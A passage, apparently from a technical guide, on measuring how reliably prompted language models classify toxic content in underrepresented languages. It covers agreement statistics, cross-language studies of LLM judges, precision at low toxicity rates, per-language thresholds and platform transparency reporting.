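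Malformed answers do the most damage when a program assigns a default label. A common shortcut is to search the answer for "TOXIC" and record ACCEPTABLE if the word is missing. An empty answer, a refusal and a correct label written in Hausa then all become ACCEPTABLE, while "not toxic" becomes TOXIC. These errors are easy to miss because every post still gets a label.

The program should record one of four outcomes: TOXIC, ACCEPTABLE, BLOCKED or INVALID. It should also save the raw answers so that a person can read the invalid ones and see whether a small change to the prompt would fix them. Retrying invalid answers is reasonable as long as the report also gives the rate of invalid answers before retries, since each retry costs money and a high initial rate suggests that the model does the task poorly. Comparing label probabilities avoids invalid answers, though it can't prevent blocks.

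### Agreement beyond chance

Even when every post gets a valid label, accuracy can hide a classifier that has learned almost nothing. Suppose that native speakers label 50 of 1,000 posts as toxic, and a classifier produces these results:

| | Classifier answers TOXIC | Classifier answers ACCEPTABLE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 toxic posts | 5 | 45 |
| 950 acceptable posts | 55 | 895 |

The classifier is right on 900 posts, an accuracy of 90%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept to their own share of toxic labels:

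κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90. The native speakers call 5% of posts toxic and the classifier 6%, so chance agreement pₑ is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.896. Kappa is therefore 0.004 / 0.104, or about 0.04, barely above the chance level of 0. With 500 toxic and 500 acceptable posts and 50 errors in each group, accuracy would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

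Weighted kappa suits graded scales because it penalises confusing 1 with 3 more than confusing 1 with 2. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of labellers and can be used when some labels are missing. Both have the same zero point and maximum as kappa.

Macro F1 would also reveal the failure of the classifier in the table, but kappa lets us compare the model and the annotators on the same scale. AfriHate's annotators agreed much more closely in some languages than in others, so a model with a kappa of 0.5 may do about as well as a person in one language and much worse in another.

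Kappa is hard to compare across test sets, however, because it depends on how common toxic posts are. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones has a kappa of 0.75 when half the posts are toxic. When 2% are toxic, the same classifier has a kappa of 0.36, although its accuracy rises from 87.5% to 94.7%. A low kappa on a random sample of posts therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is bad. Kappa needs to appear next to the raw agreement and the share of toxic posts.

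### What kappa revealed in 28 languages

RTP-LX illustrates how much the choice of measure matters, although the models it tested date from May 2024 and are now far behind. de Wynter and colleagues started with 1,000 English prompts taken from Reddit. Professional translators adapted them to each language, replacing American references with local ones where they could. Native speakers then added 50 to 100 prompts per language that were offensive in their own culture, contained no profanity and were hard to translate into English. Three annotators per language scored every text for overall toxicity and for seven specific harms, and their agreement averaged a weighted kappa of 0.62.

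Of the ten language models tested, the guard model Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with the annotators but the second-lowest weighted kappa. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest weighted kappa, at about 0.40, and the small model Gemma 2B had the lowest, at about 0.08.

Llama Guard could score so well on raw agreement because it rated each text for eight things separately. A text full of insults usually contains no self-harm or sexual content, so a model that gives everything the lowest score will be right much of the time. In the paper's other results, Llama Guard had almost no false positives on harmless text and failed to detect insults or general toxicity. These results suggest that it under-flags, although the paper suggests that it might over-flag.

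The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They did worst on microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity, where the harm depends on context. On the three-point scales, they tended to choose "absent" or "explicit" and skip the middle score, which annotators used for text that is harmful only in context. A single accuracy figure over all eight ratings hides this weakness.

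Agreement was up to about 10 points lower in languages with less text online. But Swahili is the only sub-Saharan language in RTP-LX, and most of the other languages have plenty of text on the web, so the dataset can't show how much lower agreement would be in Twi or Tigrinya.

### Different models, same texts

When labels from native speakers are scarce, a cheap substitute is to check whether several models agree. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models judged a chatbot's answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, visas and hiring, and to 56 requests involving overt harms such as violence and crime. The team translated the requests and answers from English into five other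 languages with Google Translate.

The table shows how far the six models agreed on whether an answer was safe.

| Language | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 79.1% | −0.01 | 91.2% | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 75.3% | −0.03 | 89.5% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 77.7% | −0.04 | 90.3% | 0.42 |

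(The published advice results for French and Farsi are identical in every column, probably through a copying error, so the table leaves both languages out.)

On financial advice, the models agreed on about three-quarters of the answers but did no better than chance. Most of them labeled nearly everything safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice. This disagreement is about policy and is just as strong in English. Stating in the prompt whether chatbots may give financial advice would probably remove much of it.

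Agreement on overt harm, which is closer to toxicity, was well above chance. Raw agreement barely changed between English and Telugu, but alpha fell from 0.60 to 0.42. This drop is uncertain because there were only 56 requests, but it would not have been visible from the percentages alone.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same verdict on the same advice in all six languages. Ranking the models by this raw consistency would put the least informative one first, because GPT-4o Mini was consistent 100% of the time by calling every answer safe. Its alpha is undefined, since labels that never vary give no evidence that a model can tell texts apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw consistency, 80%, but the highest alpha, 0.58.

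Only part of the inconsistency comes from language. When the researchers kept the answers in English and changed only their style, Gemini 2.5 Flash's alpha was 0.34, lower than the 0.46 it reached across languages. The models also ran with their default level of random sampling, so some verdicts would probably have changed even on identical text.

### The same model on original and translated text

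Another check needs only one classifier. The classifier labels a text in its original language, then labels an English translation made by a separate system. If the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, used GPT-4o to judge chatbots' replies to harmful requests. Some requests were written in Igbo or Swahili, and others were in English with an instruction to reply in one of those languages. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team then translated samples of the replies with NLLB and Microsoft's Azure translator and had GPT-4o score the translations.

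| Replies | Same label after NLLB | Same label after Azure | All three labels the same | Harmful, original → NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, request in Igbo | 72.4% | 72.6% | 60.3% | 46.6% → 57.1% |
| Swahili, request in Swahili | 83.1% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% → 58.8% |
| Igbo, request in English | 85.8% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% → 57.4% |
| Swahili, request in English | 90.1% | 92.8% | 85.5% | 49.7% → 49.1% |

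With Azure, agreement ranged from 72.6% to 92.8%. These samples were about half harmful by design, so class imbalance doesn't inflate the figures. NLLB's agreement in the first row corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, which is poor for a model compared with itself. The Azure samples had only 73 to 83 replies each, so any one figure could be off by up to ten points.

In three of the four rows, the NLLB translations shifted the labels towards "harmful" by more than chance would explain. For requests in Igbo, 31 replies went from safe to harmful and 14 went the other way. GPT-4o may have missed harm in Igbo that it detected in English, or NLLB may have turned clumsy Igbo into fluent English, which made bad instructions look more usable. No Igbo or Swahili speakers labelled the replies, so the study can't show which label was right.

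The direction of the shift also depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues found the reverse with slurs, because translation removed them and left harmless English. Instructions for committing a crime keep their meaning in translation much better than slang does, so translating posts may not reveal more abuse.

Many of the changes involved borderline replies. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement rose to about 90–95%. A threshold in the middle of the scale makes any classifier look less stable, because small changes in score cross it easily.

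Nawal and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score replies in their original languages. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.73 in Swahili, 0.70 in Haitian Creole, 0.61 in Igbo and 0.49 in Lao. Gemini labeled fewer replies harmful than GPT-4o did in every language, so the estimated amount of harm would depend on which model scored the replies. The comparison covers only replies that Gemini could score, so it excludes any blocked answers.

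### Studies that find high agreement

Other recent studies are much more encouraging. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human labels for 3,840 replies, in ten languages, from models that read both images and text. GPT-5's labels matched the human ones 93.4% of the time, and those of the guard model Qwen-Guard matched 92.6% of the time. In the AfriGuard study, Amharic and Swahili reviewers accepted 92% to 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for chatbot replies, and Yoruba reviewers accepted 87% to 90%.

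The table sets these results beside three comparisons that report kappa.

| Model and people | Languages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Shi and colleagues | Ten, all with plenty of text | 93.4% raw |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Azime and colleagues | Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba | 87% to 96% raw |
| GPT-4o, Nawal and colleagues | English, Chinese, Hindi | 78% to 85% raw, weighted kappa 0.72 to 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe* | Twelve South Asian languages | Kappa 0.64 |
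| GPT-4 Turbo, de Wynter and colleagues | 28 | Weighted kappa about 0.40 |

Class imbalance probably doesn't explain the 93.4% raw agreement that Shi and colleagues report. Across their full benchmark, the three model families they checked gave harmful replies about 23%, 40% and 56% of the time. If about 40% of the checked sample was harmful, 93.4% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.86, which is excellent. This is only an estimate because the sample was not random, but the harmful share would have to be very small for class imbalance to account for the high agreement.

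The choice of languages is a better explanation. The ten were Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish, none of them underrepresented. Even so, GPT-5 agreed most with people in English (95.8%) and least in Finnish (91.4%). The task, deciding whether a reply helped with a harmful request, was also fairly clear-cut. Sarcasm and local insults leave more room for disagreement.

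AfriGuard's figures cover underrepresented languages, so they are the strongest evidence that a current model can judge text in them. But the reviewers saw GPT-5.6 Sol's label and were asked whether they agreed with it. People tend to accept a plausible label they are shown, so agreement would probably have been lower if the reviewers had labelled the replies without seeing it. AfriGuard also reports raw acceptance rates, and if most replies fell into one category, a judge could get a high rate by choosing that category nearly every time.

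Raw agreement can even rank two languages in the opposite order from weighted kappa. In the check by Nawal and colleagues, one native speaker per language scored 400 replies. English had the highest exact agreement (85%) and Hindi the lowest (78%), but weighted kappa was slightly higher in Hindi (0.734) than in English (0.720). GPT-4o therefore seems to judge Hindi worse only when agreement is measured by percentages.

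IndicSafe gives the best evidence on a wide range of less-resourced languages, including Odia, Punjabi and Nepali. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 chatbot replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.67 between the annotators. By this measure, an old model was almost as reliable as a second person, but an average over twelve languages could hide poor agreement in one of them.

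Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety label in all twelve languages. This is weak evidence about the judge, because the chatbots wrote a new reply in each language and the replies may have differed in safety. Requiring all twelve labels to match is also a very strict test. If each label independently had an 85% chance of being the expected one, all twelve would match only about 14% of the time.

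The results suggest that strong models can match people on clear cases in well-resourced languages, and perhaps in several African ones. They don't justify skipping the check against human labels in a new language, which often happens. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models to grade text in multilingual settings. Of these, 23 compared the model with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Three papers graded text in low-resource languages with no such comparison, and 15 of the 33 relied on a single family of models. The only sub-Saharan languages in any of the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

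### A checklist for each language

These checks need a few hundred native posts with labels from native speakers. Report each result for one language at a time.

1. **Blocked rate.** Count blocked answers separately for toxic and acceptable posts, after retrying to rule out connection errors. Give recall twice, with blocked posts counted as toxic and as acceptable.
2. **Invalid rate.** Count answers that the program couldn't read, before and after any retry. Have someone who knows the language read them, since some may be correct labels in the wrong language.
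3. **Kappa with native speakers.** The speakers should label the posts without seeing the model's answers. Report raw agreement, the share of toxic posts and the kappa between the speakers alongside it. On 300 posts of which half are toxic, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.08. With 30 toxic posts among the 300, the margin is about twice as wide.
4. **Repeat runs.** Label the same posts three times with the same prompt and settings, and count the posts whose label changes. Differences no larger than this are probably noise.
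5. **A second model.** Choose one from a different developer and calculate its kappa with the first. Native speakers should review the posts on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because both models may have missed the same local insult.

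## From error rates to moderation decisions

When GPT-4.1 classified the Balkan comments without a description of the video, 94% of the comments it flagged were toxic. But 51% of all the comments in that test were toxic. The share is far lower on most platforms, where the same error rates would make most of its flags wrong.

### What happens when toxic comments are rare

Precision depends on the share of comments that are toxic (π), the recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

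precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If 2% of 100,000 comments are toxic, there are 2,000 toxic comments and 98,000 acceptable ones. In the test by Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, GPT-4.1 caught 1,338 of 2,300 toxic comments, a recall of 0.582, so it would catch about 1,160 of the 2,000. It wrongly flagged 86 of 2,200 acceptable comments, a rate of 0.039, so it would wrongly flag about 3,830 of the 98,000. Its precision would then be 1,160 / (1,160 + 3,830), or about 23%.

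| Model | Toxic, caught | Acceptable, flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,160 | 3,830 | 94% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1, video described | 1,380 | 4,680 | 94% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,030 | 3,700 | 93% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video described | 1,570 | 13,500 | 86% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, video described | 1,580 | 20,800 | 80% | 7% |

Gemini with a description had the best F1 in the test, at 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4.1 with a description. When 2% of comments are toxic, Gemini's F1 falls to 0.18 and GPT-4.1's to 0.34. At that rate, Gemini would catch about 190 more toxic comments than GPT-4.1 but wrongly flag about 8,800 more acceptable ones.

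Rearranging the formula shows why:

toxic flags / wrong flags = π / (1 − π) × R / F

When 2% of the content is toxic, the first fraction on the right is 1/49, so R must be 49 times F for half of the flags to be correct. But R is 15 times F for GPT-4.1 without a description and less than 6 times F for Gemini.

These forecasts are rough. Sampling error in the false positive rate alone means that GPT-4.1's precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 28%. The researchers also favoured videos with visible controversy, where harmless comments are probably harder to tell from abuse, so the false positive rate could be lower in practice. The forecasts also assume that 2% of comments are toxic. Precision would be 62% if 10% were toxic and 7% if 0.5% were.

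### A representative day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how rare hate speech is and how well detectors find it. They drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries, from nearly all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. None of the eight languages is underrepresented, but the samples from Kenya and Nigeria resemble the setting of a platform that serves Swahili or Hausa speakers.

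Hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya and 0.3% in Nigeria to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. The two classes together must therefore average at least 2.5% of tweets, so 2% is a plausible figure for toxic content in general but too high for hate speech alone.

Tonneau and colleagues tested two small prompted models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B), publicly available trained classifiers, and Google's Perspective. They scored each by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ordering would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets, under 2% here. The table compares Llama's results on existing hate speech datasets with its results on the random tweets, and includes the best result from any trained system on those tweets.

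| Tweets | Llama, existing datasets | Llama, random tweets | Best trained system, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 33.5 | 7.3 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 39.4 | 7.2 | 34.1 |
| German | 18.9 | 5.8 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 15.5 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 62.8 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 10.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.8 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | 39.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| India | 50.9 | 13.4 | 42.9 |
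| Nigeria | 32.0 | 2.6 | 30.9 |
| United States | 38.8 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| Kenya | 24.3 | 1.5 | 9.1 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that existing datasets greatly overestimate real performance. This is true of the share of flags that will be correct. But the detectors may not be much worse at telling hateful tweets from others, because average precision falls when hate becomes rarer, even if the detector separates the two equally well. The same effect complicates comparisons between countries, since India has both the most hate and the highest score. Kenya's score is also very uncertain because its sample contains only 31 hateful tweets.

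Some of the errors depend on how hate speech is defined. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. A platform that bans all abuse would count many of those as correct. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to report it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

In Nigeria, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9 and Perspective scored 8.6. Part of that lead may arise because the annotation guidelines partly follow the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier. Across the twelve samples, detectors did better where existing datasets cover the groups that people attack on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data showed no such relationship. Existing datasets contain too little political hate in particular, which is a good reason to label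 it, as AfriHate does.

The prompted models are small and have long been superseded, so the gap between prompted and trained systems may not hold today. Hate is still rare, however, so even a current model with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless posts than hateful ones.

### Getting a score from a prompted classifier

A score lets the platform set a threshold that balances missed harm against over-flagging, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. The simplest score is the probability of TOXIC divided by the sum of the probabilities of both labels, so 0.30 for TOXIC and 0.12 for ACCEPTABLE give 0.71. If the service returns only text, the platform can prompt the model for a number from 0 to 100, or run the same prompt ten times and count how often the answer is TOXIC.

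In African languages, the confidence a model states seems to be a less reliable score than the probability it assigns to a label. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared these kinds of score on exam questions in 16 African languages. One measure was AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Label probabilities reached 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English, while stated confidence reached 0.54 and 0.71. These results may not carry over to moderation with the best current models, because exam questions are a different task from spotting abuse and the seven models tested were much weaker open ones of up to 32 billion parameters.

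A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that a post is toxic, so about 80% of the posts that score around 0.8 should be toxic. A builder can check this by sorting the development posts into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with its share of toxic posts. The sample must resemble the platform, because calibration depends on how common toxic posts are. If a score of 0.9 is accurate on a sample that is half toxic, a post with that score has 9 to 1 odds of being toxic. On a platform where 2% of posts are toxic, those odds are 49 times lower, which is a probability of about 16%.

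A well-calibrated score can still be useless. If 2% of a platform's posts are toxic, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish toxic posts from the rest. Grimbly recalibrated the scores in each language, which cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. But recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the models could still answer only about 8% of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that to 51%.

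### Why an English threshold may not carry over

A threshold chosen on English posts can let through more errors in another language, or send far more cases to human reviewers than planned. Recent studies found both problems with typed decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, much like a prompted classifier whose label probabilities the program reads.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 of these models on tasks in 14 languages. Accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. They set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right. With the same thresholds, only 90.6% of accepted answers were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers roughly doubled.

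Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, mostly found the other failure, in which correct answers are sent to a person unnecessarily. Three commercial models sorted requests to a voice assistant, and the program accepted any answer with a probability of at least 0.9. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached that threshold for 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. The accepted answers were rarely wrong in any language. The model was often right in Swahili but assigned its answers lower probabilities, and 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person although the model's answer was correct, compared with 22% in English. The standard calibration measure hardly differed between languages for this model, so checking calibration alone would have missed the problem.

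When thresholds fitted on English are used in other languages, the task seems to determine whether fewer answers are accepted or more of the accepted answers are wrong. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set thresholds on English data so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong, then applied them to other languages on two tasks. On voice-assistant requests, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but fewer answers were accepted. For one model, Jev, the share accepted was 47% in English and 11% in Swahili. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, 7.8% to 12.4% of accepted answers were wrong even in German and French, and error rates were higher in languages with less web text.

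Toxicity probably behaves more like the second task, since it also depends on what a text implies. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the toxic texts of RTP-LX was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English, while accuracy at sorting texts by topic was almost as high in other languages as in English. The Swahili drop may overstate the models' weakness, because Šuppa and Kopčan found that the local annotators' toxicity score differed from the English one for 54% of the matched texts. Even so, the eleven typed models that Šuppa and Kopčan tested predicted local judgements poorly. On the graded toxicity scale, the best model's error was only 7% lower than that of a constant guess based on how common each score is.

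The reason confidence stays high when accuracy falls is less clear. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions in well-resourced languages also raises their confidence in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy. That would produce the pattern Du and colleagues found, but not the low confidence in Swahili that Yao and colleagues found.

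The practical remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. Du and colleagues refitted theirs with 50, 200 and 500 labelled items per language, which brought accuracy on new items to 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9%. Going from 200 to 500 labels therefore added only 0.2 points. But the models then accepted only 60% of the Tamil items, compared with 85% in English, so a language-specific threshold restores the error rate by leaving more items for people to review.

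A team with very few toxic examples can set a threshold from acceptable posts alone. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses a similar method to detect toxicity added by machine translation. Where possible, it sets a threshold for each language pair using harmless sentences written by professionals, aiming for a false positive rate of about 5%. For moderation, ordinary posts would be a better basis than polished sentences, and a 5% rate is too high for most purposes. If 2% of 100,000 comments were toxic, that rate would produce 4,900 false alarms.

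### Choosing a use by the cost of an error

With calibrated scores, the right threshold follows from the two costs. If a false alarm costs A and a missed toxic post costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of toxicity is above

A / (A + M)

Suppose a false alarm takes a reviewer half a minute, and the platform considers a missed insult 20 times as bad. The platform should then send a post to review when the probability that it is toxic is above 1/21, or about 5%. If deleting an acceptable post is nine times as bad as leaving a toxic one up, the threshold for deletion is 90%. Nobody can measure exactly how bad these errors are, but writing down estimates forces a platform to decide how many errors of one kind it will accept to avoid the other.

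| Use | What a false alarm does | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a review queue | A reviewer reads a harmless post early | Toxic posts cluster near the top in that language |
| Flagging for human review | A reviewer reads a post that needed no review | Reviewers can handle the number of flags |
| Hiding until someone reviews | The writer is silenced for hours or days | Most flags are correct, and review is fast |
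| Automatic removal | The writer loses the post, and perhaps the account | Nearly all flags are correct, and appeals work |

GPT-4.1's error rates would be unacceptable for removal, because three of every four deleted comments would be harmless. They look much better for review, where reviewers would read about 5,000 comments instead of 100,000 and find 58% of the toxic ones. A ranked queue is safer still because it needs no threshold, but each language should have its own queue. If scores tend to be lower in Swahili, a shared queue would put Swahili abuse behind English abuse, and reviewers might never reach it.

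Review takes a lot of labor even with a useful ranking. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching over 80% of hateful tweets with the best public detectors would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. In Kenya, 10% was 19,300 tweets a day, which would occupy 20 full-time reviewers at half a minute per tweet. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of the samples.

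Automatic removal also needs far more evidence than most test sets can provide. For 90% of removals to be correct when 2% of posts are toxic, a classifier with GPT-4.1's recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.13%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a team would have to test about 2,300 acceptable posts without a false positive. A check that requires less labeling is to run the classifier without letting it remove anything and have native speakers label 200 of the posts it would have removed. If 180 are toxic, precision is 90%, give or take four points. Measuring recall would also require labeling posts that the classifier passed.

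### Whether a weak classifier is better than none

Muhammad and colleagues advise against automatic removal and want native or near-native speakers to review posts. They cite documented censorship in the Global South by systems that spot keywords out of context, and moderation that focuses on prominent people while campaigns against minorities go unnoticed. Tonneau and colleagues also reject automatic moderation with public detectors, partly because it would probably delete posts that argue against hate. Dan and colleagues warn that current methods of reducing toxicity can suppress legitimate speech in dialects or mixed languages, or about identity. A false positive rate averaged over all posts would hide that harm if it falls mainly on a small group.

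The argument against making every decision wait for a native speaker is that many communities have no reviewers who speak their language, so the alternative to a poor classifier is often no moderation. Muhammad and colleagues also list absent moderation among the documented failures. Where abuse leads to violence, leaving it up also harms people.

This argument strongly supports using an imperfect classifier but only weakly supports letting it delete posts. A platform with one part-time Tigrinya reviewer gains a lot from a ranked queue. A platform with no reviewer can still ask writers to reconsider a flagged post before it goes up. Tonneau and colleagues cite this measure as effective, and a false alarm delays the writer by a few seconds. Temporarily hiding posts may be defensible in an emergency if the classifier has passed a local test and writers can appeal to someone who reads the language.

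Better detection also won't help when platforms fail to act on decisions they have already made. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic cite a 2021 investigation in which nearly half of the reported posts in Balkan languages stayed online, even after Facebook and Twitter had confirmed that the posts broke their rules.

Appeals matter even when people are involved in moderation decisions. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies in the EU overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so this figure isn't the platforms' overall error rate.

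### What platforms have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these figures down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common reporting template that includes accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. The first reports from very large platforms in this format cover July to December 2025.

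The EU's 24 official languages include Maltese and Latvian, so the Act should lead to published figures for at least two underrepresented languages, but it requires none for Hausa, Twi or Serbian. Small companies are exempt from the general reporting duty unless they run very large platforms.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight platforms.

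| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
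| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

(Trujillo and colleagues also write, in another passage, that LinkedIn reported by country.)

YouTube's figures for user content also show high accuracy despite very low recall. Breaking figures down by country helps little, because a figure for Latvia includes posts in both Latvian and Russian. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

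The near-perfect recall that X reported is hard to interpret without knowing how X looked for the posts its systems missed. These overall figures also combine different kinds of harm and don't separate prompted language models from other automated systems, so they can't show how well a prompted classifier handles toxic posts in Maltese, or whether any of these platforms uses one. Automated decisions are nonetheless routine. TikTok marked about 91% of the moderation decisions it filed in the EU's public database as fully automated.

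### When the provider changes the model

A threshold and an error rate apply only to one version of one model. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two of the three services included a dated version in every response, but OpenAI's model name included no version, so users couldn't tell from it whether the model had changed. Dated versions are safer, though Šuppa and Kopčan warn that providers may retire them.

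A new version of a model can do well in English and badly in other languages. Du and colleagues tested two models from the same developer that were built on different base models. One was 3 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and the other was 15 points less accurate. They also trained a model on extra English examples of judging whether a text is relevant to a search. Its accuracy on that task in Tamil fell from 94% to 67%, while its accuracy in English changed by no more than 3 points. A provider that tested only in English would have seen no reason to hold back such an update.

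The simplest protection is a private set of about 300 labeled native posts per language, which a program sends to the model every week. Some of its answers will change by chance. When Šuppa and Kopčan repeated part of their test on the same day, up to 3.5% of the answers changed, depending on the model. On 300 posts, ten changes could be noise, but 30 would be a good reason to stop automatic actions and investigate. It also helps to track the share of live posts that the classifier flags. A sudden jump may mean that the model has changed, or that an election or a riot has changed what people write. A native speaker can usually tell which by reading a sample of the new flags.

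Before moving to a new version, a team should run it alongside the old one on the same live posts, without using its output to moderate them. Native speakers then label a sample of the posts on which the two versions disagree, and the team refits the threshold for each language and measures the blocked answers again. The weekly set also needs fresh posts every few months, because a model that still recognises older insults may miss new ones.
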